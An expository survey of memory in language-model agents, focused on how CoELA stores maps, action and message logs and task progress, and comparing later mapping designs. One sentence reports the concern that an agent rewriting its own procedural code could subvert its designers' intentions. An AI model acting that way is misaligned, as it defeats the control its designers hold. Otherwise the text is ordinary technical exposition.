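# Memory modules for language-model agents: semantic maps, episodic logs and pre-existing knowledge

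## Memory in language-model agents and how CoELA divides it

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model observations and carries out the actions the model chooses. An observation might be a user's message, the output of a web search or a camera image that other software has turned into text. An action might be a reply, a line of code or a robot's next move. The language model is called the agent's backbone. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, including a memory module that stores information outside the model and supplies it in later calls.

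### Why an agent needs a memory module

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning they retain no information between calls. Suppose a household robot opens a cabinet and finds it empty. Unless the surrounding program writes that fact into the next prompt, the language model has no record of it, and the robot may well open the same cabinet again.

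Pasting the whole history into every prompt works for short tasks, but a long-running agent produces more text than a model can read in one call (its context window). Many systems therefore compress the older part into a running summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes how each round of compression tends to drop rare details. In Du's example, a user's instruction never to call the production database directly, given once on the first day, can vanish by the third round. A larger window postpones the problem, but the computation in the model's attention mechanism grows with the square of the text's length. Models have also recalled material from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material at either end, although the best-known experiments on this used models from 2023 and the effect may be smaller in current models.

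A large context window also leaves most decisions about memory design open. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from long-context modelling, which concerns how much text a model can process at once, and from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant passages from a document collection. A memory module needs retrieval too, to choose which stored entries to put into the prompt, but its designer must also decide what to store, how to represent it, when to update or delete it, and what to do when two entries conflict.

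Even with an unlimited window, an agent would have to deal with things it cannot currently see. A robot in the kitchen receives no image of the bedroom, where a partner may be moving objects around. Decision theorists call this partial observation. The standard treatment gives the decision-maker a belief state, a summary of everything observed so far that stands in for the true state of the world. Du casts agent memory in this role with two equations:

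aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the input at step t, M the contents of memory, g the active goals and π the backbone with its prompt. The function R retrieves the entries relevant to the current input, and the backbone chooses the action a. The environment then returns feedback o and possibly a reward signal r. The function U updates memory with the outcome, and may add new entries or merge, correct or delete older ones. Ideally M would be a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary to which the full history would add nothing useful for choosing an action, but real stores fall short of this. Because actions depend on memory and the next state of memory depends on the action, one bad entry can distort many later steps.

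### Four kinds of memory, from psychology to CoALA

The names for the parts of a memory module come from psychology. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin (1968) proposed that human memory consists of a brief sensory register, a small short-term store and a long-term store. Endel Tulving (1972) divided long-term memory into episodic memory, for particular events tied to a time and place, and semantic memory, for general facts and concepts. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch (1974) recast the short-term store as working memory, in which people hold and manipulate information while they reason. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which traces this lineage for agents, credits Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) with the concept of procedural memory, the skills and habits that show in performance more than in explicit recall. Psychologists do not regard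 the boundaries as sharp. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the episodic, semantic and procedural split a useful idealization even for humans, because repeatedly reactivating memories of events seems to gradually turn them into more general schemas.

The division reached artificial intelligence through cognitive architectures, programs that imitate the organisation of human thought. One influential architecture is Soar, which John Laird and colleagues have developed since the 1980s. It runs on productions, rules that pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated productions with a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar's working memory holds current perceptions, goals and the intermediate results of reasoning. Its procedural memory holds the productions, its semantic memory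 holds facts about the world, and its episodic memory holds sequences of the agent's past behaviour. In each cycle, Soar compares the conditions of its rules with working memory and applies the rule that fits best.

Architectures of this kind need many handwritten rules and a world that logical predicates can describe. Language models ease both demands, and Sumers and colleagues proposed keeping the architecture while putting a language model at its centre. Their framework, CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), has four memories:

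- Working memory is a data structure with the information active in the current decision cycle: fresh observations, entries retrieved from other stores, and the agent's goals. The program builds each prompt from a part of it.
- Episodic memory contains experience from earlier decision cycles, such as past events or the complete record of a game.
- Semantic memory contains knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. It can be a fixed reference text such as Wikipedia, or facts that the agent adds as it goes.
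- Procedural memory contains knowledge of how to do things. Part of it is implicit in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and part is explicit in the agent's code.

An agent can start with empty episodic and semantic memories, but someone has to write the initial code in its procedural memory. Sumers and colleagues also consider later changes to procedural memory much riskier than adding an episodic or semantic entry, because such changes can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

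Du illustrates the four layers of memory with a customer-service agent that handles returned goods. Working memory holds the current request, and episodic memory holds records of earlier returns. After hundreds of returns, the agent may have distilled a rule about which customers qualify for express replacement, and this rule belongs to semantic memory. Procedural memory holds the script for processing a return. Rewriting many past episodes into shorter general lessons, such as the replacement rule, is called consolidation. Du judges that most current systems implement only two of the four layers well and move information between layers by crude rules of thumb.

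### CoELA and its two test environments

CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent) applies this scheme to a simulated household robot. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the agent in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. Its design was inspired by Soar and other cognitive architectures, and it works with a partner, which can be a second CoELA, a conventional planning program or a person. The main experiments used GPT-4 as the underlying language model.

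The agent has five modules. Perception extracts objects and a local map from camera images. Memory stores what the other modules will need later. Communication drafts messages to the partner. Planning chooses the next high-level action, such as going to another room or picking up an object, and execution turns that choice into movements.

Zhang and colleagues work through one pass of the loop in a simulated house. The environment sends a colour image and a depth image, each 512 by 512 pixels. The perception module outlines the objects, computes their positions and records what each agent in view is carrying. The memory module adds these results to its semantic map, whose cells record whether a space is occupied and what kind of thing is there, and updates its record of the agents. The communication module then retrieves the map, the task progress (the record of which subgoals are done), the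 states of both agents and the recent actions and messages. It converts these to text and has the backbone draft the best message to send at that moment.

The planning module then calls the backbone again, with much the same text plus a list of available actions. Sending the drafted message is one of those actions, so the planner must choose between sending it and doing something else. In the example, the planner chooses to explore the living room, and the memory module logs the choice. The execution module looks up the procedure for exploring, finds a shortest path on the map and issues one primitive action, a half-metre step forward. The agent then receives a new observation and the loop repeats.

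Drafting a message before deciding whether to send it makes sense because communication takes time in both test environments. In ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), two agents search a house for ten target objects, either food or small belongings such as pens and purses, and carry as many as possible to a goal position within 3,000 frames. An agent can carry two objects at a time without a container, and a container holds up to three, so containers are worth looking for. Messages are limited to 500 characters per frame. The test set has 24 episodes.

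Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) has five household activities, including washing dishes and setting a dinner table. Each task has three to five subgoals, written as predicates with counts. For example, `ON(plate, dinnertable): 2` means two plates on the dinner table. The agents have 250 steps, and each message uses one. The visual version gives the agent images, while the symbolic version gives it a list of the objects in its current room with their locations and states. The test set has ten episodes.

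Zhang and colleagues model both environments as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication. Each agent acts on its own sensor readings and the messages it has received. Sending a message counts as an action, and each action carries a penalty for the team. No central controller pools what the two agents see. As a result, when the partner moves an object that CoELA cannot see, CoELA's memory of that object becomes wrong, and only a later observation or message can correct it.

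### What CoELA keeps in each store

Zhang and colleagues model the memory module on human long-term memory and divide it into three stores.

| Store | Contents | When CoELA writes it | Modules that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Map of the surroundings | At each new observation | Communication, planning, execution |
| Semantic | Task progress | Starts at zero; updated whenever the agent is in range of the goal position | Communication, planning |
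| Semantic | The agent's own state: position, objects in hand | At each new observation | Communication, planning |
| Semantic | The partner's state | Whenever the partner is in view | Communication, planning |
| Episodic | Past actions (the last K) | At each new high-level action | Communication, planning |
| Episodic | Past messages (the last D) | At each message sent or received | Communication, planning |
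| Procedural | Code for carrying out high-level actions | Before the task, by the developers | Planning (for the list of options), execution |
| Procedural | Weights of the language model and the object detector | In training; afterwards only by further training | Perception, communication, planning |

The stores also differ in how they change. New observations update the semantic store in place, so it holds the latest state the agent has observed. The episodic log grows one entry at a time and loses its oldest entries once it reaches the limit. The procedural store doesn't change during a task.

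*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but faults it for grouping facts and experiences as long-term memory without different rules for keeping them. It argues that a fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting pattern of behaviour. CoELA's semantic map and episodic log already work roughly this way, but only within a single task, and the agent discards old log entries without first drawing any lesson from them.

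CoELA's nearest equivalent to working memory is the prompt that the program assembles for each call to the language model, though CoELA has no store by that name. Under CoALA's wider definition, working memory would also include any data structure that carries goals and current perceptions from one cycle to the next. CoELA keeps much of that information in its semantic store.

### Where the labels disagree

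CoELA's classification differs most clearly from others in its treatment of task progress, which it puts in semantic memory with the map. Soar keeps goals and current perceptions in working memory, and CoALA keeps active goals there too. Han and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise assign transient task state and active goals to working memory. Du's equations treat active goals as a separate input, g, to the choice of action, rather than as part of memory. Working memory is the more natural label for a record such as "two of three plates delivered", which will change within minutes and has no use after the task. Zhang and colleagues evidently use "semantic" for everything the agent has on record about the current state of the world, including the agent itself.

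This usage was unremarkable in 2023. CoALA's definition of semantic memory is broad enough to cover the map, and Sumers and colleagues cite a robot's semantic map as an example. The term has since narrowed. Huang and colleagues, who sorted 218 papers from 2023 to 2025, define semantic memory as abstract knowledge that stays stable over time and does not depend on a particular situation. The position of a purse in one simulated office does not fit that definition. Their definition of episodic memory requires storage across sessions, which CoELA's log does not appear to provide, since Zhang and colleagues describe no mechanism for carrying past actions or messages over into another task. A reader familiar with the 2026 literature would probably classify most of CoELA's semantic and episodic contents as working memory.

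General knowledge of the world, such as that food is usually in the kitchen or that forks go in a dishwasher, is stored in the backbone's weights rather than in CoELA's semantic store. The backbone acquired this knowledge in training. CoELA (like CoALA) counts the weights as procedural memory, which is an awkward label because these are facts, not skills. Other schemes avoid this problem by classifying memory by where it is stored. Han and colleagues distinguish parametric memory, held in the model's parameters or internal states, from nonparametric memory, held in external text, graphs or databases. Huang and colleagues draw a similar line between internal and external memory. An older scheme in *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) makes training memory a separate category, alongside short-term and long-term memory.

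Wan, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Embodied Systems*, benchmarked 14 agents, including CoELA, and sorted memory by what the entries are about. Observation memory contains maps, task progress and the states of the agents. Dialogue memory contains the messages. Action memory contains the record of past actions and the knowledge of how to carry out plans, whether in code or in weights. Under this scheme, all of CoELA's semantic memory counts as observation memory. Its episodic log is split between dialogue and action memory, which puts the list of past actions in the same category as the code that performs them. For someone who wants to know what goes into the prompt, "observation", "dialogue" and "action" are easier to apply than Tulving's terms. They are less helpful for telling when an entry changes, because action memory includes both a log that grows with every action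 and code that stays fixed while the agent is working.

Researchers who use the same labels sometimes classify the same system differently. Reflexion, an agent from 2023, writes a short critique after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Sumers and colleagues count these critiques as semantic memory because they can record plain facts, such as the absence of a dishwasher from a kitchen. Du lists them as episodic, and so does *Procedural Graphs* (2026). Both classifications are defensible because a critique states a fact and also comes from a particular failure.

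Researchers dissatisfied with the psychological terms have proposed several alternatives. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, complain that loosely defined terms have obscured the subject and propose factual, experiential and working memory. In their account, short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components, since a single store can serve as both depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. *Memanto* (2026) describes a system with thirteen categories. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) contrasts CoALA's sorting by content with sorting by operation, which separates forming, managing and retrieving memories. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts by how a model represents information, how it updates it and how long the information lasts. These schemes classify memory by different criteria, and most of them could describe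 CoELA without contradicting one another. Han and colleagues keep the psychological words only as vocabulary and warn against treating them as evidence that machine memory works like human memory.

The choice of category can still affect whether an agent works if it leads a designer to store one kind of information by a method suited to another. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) argues that existing agent memory records the past and that the state of the current task needs separate treatment. In one of its experiments, agents relied on retrieval from memory to keep track of the task. With either Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them for later search, or a store that returned a fixed number of past exchanges, agents completed at most 2 of 128 episodes in any test condition. Omissions were the largest source of error. CoELA avoids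 this failure despite its unusual label, because its program copies the task progress into every prompt and so never has to search for it.

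## Semantic maps of the surroundings

CoELA's path-finding code uses the semantic map to steer around furniture. Its language model chooses where to go next from a short text version of the map, which leaves out most of the geometry. Later designs try to give the language model more of that geometry and to keep the map correct when objects move.

### From camera image to grid

In TDW-MAT, the transport task, mapping starts from 512-by-512-pixel colour and depth images. The depth image gives the distance to the visible surface at every pixel. Mask R-CNN, a neural network for object detection, takes the colour image and returns a mask (the set of pixels covered) for each object it recognises. Zhang and colleagues took a version trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on 53,000 images from the simulated houses.

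The program then computes where each pixel lies in the house. The camera has a 90-degree field of view, so each half of the image spans 45 degrees. The focal length in pixels is therefore

f = (512 / 2) / tan 45° = 256

A pixel u columns from the centre of the image, showing a surface at depth Z, lies this far to the side of the camera's line of sight:

X = u × Z / f

Suppose a pixel on a banana is 128 columns to the right of the image centre, at a depth of 2 m. Then X = 128 × 2 / 256 = 1 m. Map cells measure 0.125 m on each side, so the banana is 8 cells to the right of the agent and 16 cells ahead. The same calculation with rows instead of columns gives its height.

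To place the banana in the house, the program also needs the agent's own position and heading, which the simulator supplies. If the agent stands 3 m east and 5 m north of the map's corner and faces north, the banana is at (4, 7), in cell (32, 56). If the agent faces east instead, the same pixel puts the banana at (5, 4), in cell (40, 32). A real robot has to estimate its heading, and an error of 5 degrees would shift this banana by about 20 cm, or one and a half cells.

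The program repeats the calculation for every pixel to fill a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels. It then collapses the height dimension to get a top-down grid of size L × W × 3, where L and W are the length and width of the area in cells. The first of the three layers holds the class of each cell's contents: target object, container, destination or agent. The second marks occupied cells, and the third marks cells that the agent has explored. Without the third layer, the agent couldn't tell clear floor from floor it has never seen. A home of 10 by 8 metres takes 80 × 64 × 3 = 15,360 numbers in this format.

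Removing height from the map simplifies path-finding, but it puts an apple on a table and a bowl under the table in the same cell. CoELA keeps some of the lost detail elsewhere in semantic memory. It records the names, ID numbers and positions of key objects, and uses the masks to work out how the objects relate to each other.

### What recognition errors cost

The trained detector reaches a mean average precision (mAP@50) of 81.4% on the test set. The "50" means that a predicted mask counts as correct if the area it shares with the true mask is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. For each object class, average precision combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. The mAP is the mean over all classes, so it is not the percentage of objects that the detector recognises.

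To measure the effect of the detector's remaining errors, Zhang and colleagues ran the same task with perfect masks from the simulator. Two CoELA agents delivered 0.71 of the targets with Mask R-CNN and 0.85 with perfect masks. Most of the loss was in episodes with small belongings, where perfect masks raised the delivered share from 0.61 to 0.83. In food episodes, they raised it from 0.82 to 0.87. Object size is a likely reason, since by the projection formula an object 12.5 cm long, roughly a pen, spans 16 pixel columns at 2 m and only 4 at 8 m.

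The CoELA figures come from one run per condition because GPT-4 calls were expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran a pair of rule-based planners five times, and the pair gained the same amount from perfect masks (0.61 to 0.75), so the effect is probably real. It also makes sense for any planner, because an object that the detector misses never enters the map, so fetching it is never among the planner's options.

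The comparison is looser for C-WAH, the household task. Two CoELA agents needed 57 steps on average when the environment listed every object in the current room, and 92 when they had to work from images. Recognition errors may explain little of that gap, since C-WAH's image mode also supplies object masks and an agent with a camera has to turn around to see the whole room.

### What the planner gets to read

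The language model never receives the grid. A template converts the map into sentences about rooms and objects, and an example prompt from TDW-MAT shows how little survives. The agent is in the bedroom with nothing in its hands. The text lists a wicker basket in a partly explored living room, two iPods in the office and a pen in another living room. Each object has a name and a number. The prompt gives no coordinates or distances, and no indication of which rooms adjoin. It does warn that going to another room may be costly and that the agent should do so sparingly, but the model has almost nothing from which to estimate the cost. (The log of past actions carries step numbers, which give a rough idea of how long some earlier trips took.)

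In this example, GPT-4 chose the pen on the grounds that it was a target object, but the two iPods were targets too. The better trip depended on distances that the path-finder could calculate but that were not available to the planner.

Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They attribute it to the difficulty of giving spatial information to a text-only model, and warn that the agent may choose an exploration plan that sounds sensible but wastes time. They expected models that process images as well as text to help. Even without such a model, CoELA's path-finder could compute the walking distance for each option and the template could print it, which would partly address the problem.

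Spatial information alone is not enough for good planning either. Zhang and colleagues also tested the Multi-Agent Transformer, a neural network trained by trial and error, without a language model. It received a coarse map of 12 by 24 cells, with perfect perception, and the observations of both agents, but delivered 15% of the targets. The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage because rewards in this task are rare and it had to learn everything from them.

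In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) survey 297 memory designs for agents that handle images, sound or physical space. They point out that text is compact and easy to edit, but that converting perception to text can discard details nobody expected to need later. If a template records only "purse, office", no later query can recover the purse's colour or which side of the desk it was on.

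### Four later designs

A scene graph represents objects instead of grid cells. *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala et al., 2023) gives each object a node with its 3D points, a caption and a feature vector. The vector comes from CLIP, a model that assigns similar lists of numbers to pictures and phrases with similar meanings. Edges between nodes record relations such as "on" or "in".

The main difficulty in building such a graph is deciding whether a new detection is an object already in it. Gu and colleagues compare the detection with stored objects by adding two scores, each between 0 and 1. One is the share of the new points that lie within 2.5 cm of a stored point, and the other is the similarity of the feature vectors. If the highest total exceeds 1.1, the program merges the detection with that object, averages the vectors and pools the points. Otherwise it creates a new node. A mug seen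 from the other side might share only 30% of its points with the stored mug, but a similarity of 0.9 would bring the total to 1.2, enough to merge them. At the end of the tour, the vision-language model LLaVA captions up to ten views of each object. GPT-4 then condenses these into one caption and labels the relations between neighbouring objects.

*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) returns to voxels but stores more in each: its position, a feature vector, the number of observations, the time of the latest one and a reference to the image it came from. *STMA* (Lei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), whose agent plays text games, uses a knowledge graph instead of coordinates. A language model builds the graph by extracting triples from a summary of the agent's history. Each triple names two things and the relation between them, such as "fridge, in, kitchen".

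*eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) combines a map with an event record. The basic entry is a sentence about something the robot perceived, with coordinates, a time and a label for its source, such as an object detector or a scene description. Other entries summarise groups of observations, mark out tasks or track individual objects. eMEM has no entry type for rooms, so a kitchen is represented only by a cluster of positions where the robot's perception software reported one.

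| System | What it stores | How the agent looks something up | How the map changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | Grid cells with object class, occupied, explored | Path-finder uses the grid; language model gets room and object names | Each new observation updates it |
| ConceptGraphs | Objects with 3D points, feature vector and caption; relations | Language model reads captions and coordinates, or software compares vectors | Merges repeat sightings; can remove objects that a robot no longer sees |
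| DynaMem | Voxels with feature vector, time and source image | Vector comparison, an image-reading model or both, then a check by a detector | Adds new voxels and deletes those in space that now looks empty |
| STMA | Triples, without coordinates | Finds relevant things and their neighbours, then rewrites the triples as prose | New relations replace outdated ones |
| eMEM | Sentences with coordinates, time and source; summaries; objects | Ten search tools, by meaning, place, time and other keys | Adds observations, merges repeat sightings, archives old text |

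### Finding an object in the map

ConceptGraphs gives the language model much of what CoELA's template leaves out. The prompt lists each object with a caption, the size of its bounding box and the coordinates of its centre. In one scanned room, a dresser has its centre at (−0.6, 1.1, −1.2) and a vase at (2.8, −0.4, −0.8). The model can calculate that they are about 3.7 m apart in a straight line, but it would still need the path-finder to account for walls. The list grows with every object, and Gu and colleagues noted that a large building could exceed the 8,000-token limit of the GPT-4 version they used, though current models accept far more.

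Software can also search a map without a language model, by comparing CLIP's vector for the query with the vector of each object. Gu and colleagues tested both methods in a laboratory with clothes, tools and toys. The language model found the right object for all ten queries about use, such as something to fix a broken zipper temporarily, while CLIP found it for four. For the zipper, CLIP picked a backpack and the language model a roll of tape. The language model also answered every query containing a negation correctly, such as "something to drink other than soda", while CLIP got none of them right.

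Plain descriptions gave a different result in a set of scanned rooms and offices. The two methods found the object on the first guess about equally often (0.61 for the language model, 0.59 for CLIP), but with three guesses CLIP reached 0.86 and the language model 0.64. The language model depended on the captions, and human judges accepted only 71% of those, compared with 88% of the relations. Gu and colleagues attribute most caption errors to LLaVA, so a current captioning model would presumably do better. The graph also missed some small or thin objects, much like the ones CoELA had trouble delivering.

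Another weakness of vector comparison is that it always returns a result. If a user asks for a red cup in a house with only a blue one, the blue cup may well be the closest match. DynaMem therefore retrieves the latest image of the best-matching voxel's location and runs an object detector on it. If the detector finds no red cup, the system answers "not found" and the robot can explore instead.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on recorded data from nine changing environments, including queries for objects that were absent. The vector method answered 70.6% of queries correctly with the check and 59.2% without it. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 60 stored images and asking for the last one that showed the object scored 67.3%. The best method, which scored 74.5%, used vector comparison to select three images and left the final choice to the multimodal model. Human participants averaged 81.9%.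 Keeping a link from each voxel to an image also avoids part of the loss that Guo and colleagues describe, because the agent can later check the image for details that were not written down.

eMEM can combine criteria that the other maps handle separately. For "what did the robot see near the kitchen recently?", one index finds entries with a similar meaning, another restricts them by position, and an ordinary database filters by time. Its positions are less exact than they look, however. For a single sighting, eMEM records where the robot stood, not where the object was. The banana in the earlier example would be off by 2.2 m, or 18 of CoELA's cells. An agent that has to grasp things would need a second map with proper object coordinates, and Rasheed and Kabtoul suggest having the perception software supply them.

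Search by meaning may also degrade as the store fills. To stay fast, eMEM uses an approximate index that does not compare the query with every entry. Rasheed and Kabtoul compared its results with those of an exhaustive search. At the default setting, the index returned 89% of the ten closest entries in a store of 1,000, 34% in a store of 10,000 and 6% in a store of 100,000. A more thorough setting raised the last figure to 21%. They used random vectors, which are probably harder to search than the vectors of real sentences, so the decline may be smaller in a working robot. A robot that adds one observation a second would reach 100,000 entries in about 28 hours.

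### Keeping up with moved objects

A map must also lose entries. Zhang and colleagues state that each new observation updates CoELA's map but give no rule for clearing a cell whose object has gone. DynaMem has an explicit one. When a new depth image arrives, the program projects each stored voxel into it and compares the voxel's distance from the camera, d, with the measured depth D at that pixel. It deletes the voxel if

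0 < d < min(2 m, D + ε)

where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose the map has a cup 1.2 m away, and the camera now measures 1.8 m in that direction. The camera is looking through the place where the cup should be, so the program deletes the cup. If the camera instead measures 0.8 m, something is blocking the view and the cup stays on the map. The 2 m limit is there because distant depth readings are noisy. Its price is that a cup somebody has taken away stays on the map until the robot comes close.

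Liu and colleagues tested DynaMem on a wheeled robot with an arm in a kitchen, a game room and a meeting room. They rearranged each room three times and made ten requests in each to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. DynaMem completed 21 of the 30 requests, and OK-Robot, a similar system with a fixed map, completed 9. OK-Robot failed 16 times because it couldn't find an object that had moved, while DynaMem failed twice for that reason. In two New York apartments, DynaMem completed 9 of 17 requests. Only two of the eight failures came from missing the target object or confusing it with another. The other six came from where the robot stopped, how it grasped the object or how it put the object down.

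Deleting voxels made only a small difference on the recorded data. The full DynaMem system scored 70.6%, and a version that added voxels but never deleted any scored 67.8%. Much of DynaMem's advantage over OK-Robot therefore probably came from continuing to add observations, checking the latest image and exploring when the check failed.

The other designs handle movement more roughly. In a simulator, Gu and colleagues showed that a robot could remove objects from a ConceptGraphs map when it no longer saw them. On a real robot, they had a language model guess where a missing object might have gone. When the robot failed to find a NASA shirt at its recorded place, the model suggested the laundry bag. eMEM treats two sightings as the same object if their descriptions are similar enough and they lie within 5 m of each other, and then averages their coordinates. Averaging reduces noise for an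 object that stays in place, such as a refrigerator, but if someone carries a mug 4 m from the table to the sink, it can put the mug's recorded position halfway between them. The agent can still look up the individual observations, but eMEM's search does not favour recent ones unless the developer turns that option on.

### How much the maps help

Lei and colleagues tested their agent, STMA, with and without the knowledge graph that serves as its spatial memory. They used 32 tasks in TextWorld, a text game in which the agent explores unfamiliar rooms, finds ingredients and follows a recipe. With Qwen2.5-72b as the backbone, the full agent completed 23 tasks. Without spatial memory, but with a summary of its history, it completed 18. Reflexion, the best competing agent with the same backbone, completed 13, so spatial memory accounts for only part of STMA's lead. STMA also uses a second model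 call to check each action before the agent carries it out.

An inaccurate map was worse than none. In another test, Lei and colleagues extracted the triples from the raw history instead of the summary, which made the map less accurate, and the agent completed 14 tasks. The harm was greatest at the two middle levels of difficulty, where the agent completed 5 of 16 tasks, against 10 without any map. The map's format mattered much less. The agent completed 22 tasks when the planner received the triples as a plain list instead of prose. With eight tasks per level and one trial of each, differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 23 to 14 is harder to explain that way.

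Rasheed and Kabtoul evaluated eMEM on their own benchmark of 988 questions about 20 simulated houses. An open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, answered the questions using eMEM's search tools, and a second model graded the answers. The average score was 80.8 out of 100. Almost half of the questions test recall after a simulated delay, which is also the category where eMEM scored highest (89.1). If the eight categories are weighted equally, the average is 76. The lowest score, 63.8, was for questions that depend on where the robot is, such as whether there is a chair "here". Rasheed and Kabtoul attribute this mainly to the model's choice of search tools, although they expect that object coordinates would also help.

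On a smaller set of questions, the full eMEM system averaged 80.7, compared with 61.6 for a store with only vector search and a time filter. A chronological stream that favours recent entries, modelled on the 2023 Generative Agents simulation, averaged 72.6. The structure as a whole helped, but no test removed the spatial index alone, so its separate effect wasn't measured. The chronological stream, which could also look up the robot's current surroundings, equalled the full system on questions about the present location, though there were only six of these. Turning off eMEM's exact-word matching, which doesn't involve space, lowered the average to 68.7.

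A navigation experiment in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026) shows more clearly how much a map helps. Simulated robots had to find a particular object in each of 166 tasks across four scanned buildings. The robots ran the same software and differed only in their memory, an index of objects and places built from earlier exploration. A robot with no memory reached the target in 24.1% of the tasks. Two robots that had each explored about half of the space succeeded in roughly 54% to 58%. A new robot given their merged indexes succeeded in 77.1% when the request was in words and 82.5% when it was a picture. It also took much shorter routes. On a score that discounts each success by the length of the detour, it reached 0.757 with requests in words, compared with 0.172 for the robot without memory.

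Objects in these scanned buildings stay where they are, so the figures show the value of a map that is still correct. They also suggest what CoELA loses by keeping a separate map for each agent. Two CoELA agents can share what they have found only through short messages, which take time away from carrying things. Yan and colleagues merged the two indexes before the test began, so the robot that used them spent no time on sharing.

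## Task progress and the state of the agent and its partner

CoELA keeps a record of task progress, which includes how many purses the team still has to deliver. A map can lack this information even if it shows every purse in the house. Two other records describe the state of the agent and its partner.

### How CoELA updates the three records

In TDW-MAT the goal position is a bed, and the program updates the agent's progress record only when the agent is near the bed. Zhang and colleagues' example prompts call the agent Alice and its partner Bob. If Bob delivers a pen while Alice is searching the kitchen, her record stays one pen short until she returns to the bed. Bob can tell her sooner, but his message goes into the dialogue history, and the update rule for the progress record doesn't include messages. This delays updates, but it also prevents a mistaken message from marking a pen as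 delivered.

One of the conventional planning programs in the same experiments reports each completed subgoal in a fixed sentence. The receiving program extracts the subgoal and updates its own tally, which is easy because each fact always appears in the same place in the sentence. CoELA instead writes free text, which the participants in a small user study preferred but which is harder to turn into a count.

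The agent's record of itself stays current, but the partner's record keeps its last values whenever the partner is out of view.

A prompt from C-WAH, the household task, shows why a record of the partner is useful. The goal includes one apple. Alice has found an apple in the kitchen and sees Bob there holding another. Picking up the first apple is still on the list of available actions, but GPT-4 notes that Bob already has one and chooses to search a cabinet instead. Seeing Bob in the kitchen also corrects his last message, which placed him in the living room.

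### The prompt at step 1,313

The earlier TDW-MAT prompt with the pen and two iPods comes from step 1,313 of 3,000. It gives the goal as counts (3 pens, 1 lighter, 3 iPods, 2 purses and 1 key) and lists five delivered objects by name and ID number.

| Target | Goal | Delivered | Remaining | Known locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 3 | 1 | 2 | One, in a living room |
| Lighter | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
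| iPod | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both, in the office |
| Purse | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The "Remaining" column is not in the prompt, so the model has to count the delivered objects of each type and subtract. It must then compare the result with the list of rooms to find that a pen and the lighter are still missing. Unless Bob is carrying them, they are probably in the office, the kitchen or the unsearched parts of two living rooms. The model needs this information to plan the rest of the episode, because fetching the known pen and iPods will not complete the task.

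Bob's record is harder to interpret. When Alice last saw him, he was in the office holding nothing. In his latest messages, he said he was taking a basket with a key and a purse to the bedroom, then that he had delivered both. Neither the sighting nor the messages have step numbers. If Alice saw him before he picked up the basket, the sighting is out of date and he could be anywhere. If she saw him after the delivery, he may be searching the room where the two iPods are, and Alice should probably leave them to him. Printing the step number beside each sighting and message would let the model work out which happened first.

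GPT-4's answer sent Alice to fetch the pen and did not mention Bob, though the choice matches a division of labour that Alice had proposed to him earlier. As a result, Alice did not send the message that the communication module had drafted for this step, which listed her latest deliveries and asked Bob to collect the iPods. Unless Bob has been near the bed since those deliveries, his progress record is missing an iPod, a purse and a pen that the team no longer needs to find.

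### Miscounting and misreading the partner

Zhang and colleagues illustrate two failures in TDW-MAT, both involving these records. In one, GPT-4 miscounted the remaining target objects. They attribute this to unstable reasoning and call for models that reason and follow instructions better. A simpler remedy for this mistake is to have ordinary code subtract the delivered objects from the goal and print what remains.

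In the other failure, Alice saw Bob with a container in one hand and a burger in the other, inferred that he might not know how to use containers, and sent him a message explaining what to do. Bob was already putting the burger into the container. Alice's record of Bob includes his position and the objects he holds, but not his current action. Because an action in TDW-MAT takes several frames, an agent halfway through loading a container looks the same in this record as one carrying the two objects separately.

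Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the planner's level of abstraction, since the language model chooses among high-level actions and receives no information about the movements that make them up. It might have helped to store two or three recent sightings of the partner instead of one, or to wait a moment before spending time on a message.

### Tracking what the partner believes

A list of objects in Bob's hands leaves out what he knows and what he intends to do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, add both to the agent's memory. Their system, CoBel-World, runs in the same two environments as CoELA and writes its beliefs in a simple notation:

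Alice BEL ⟨Bob HOLD banana⟩

Alice BEL (Bob BEL ⟨apple IN bedroom⟩)

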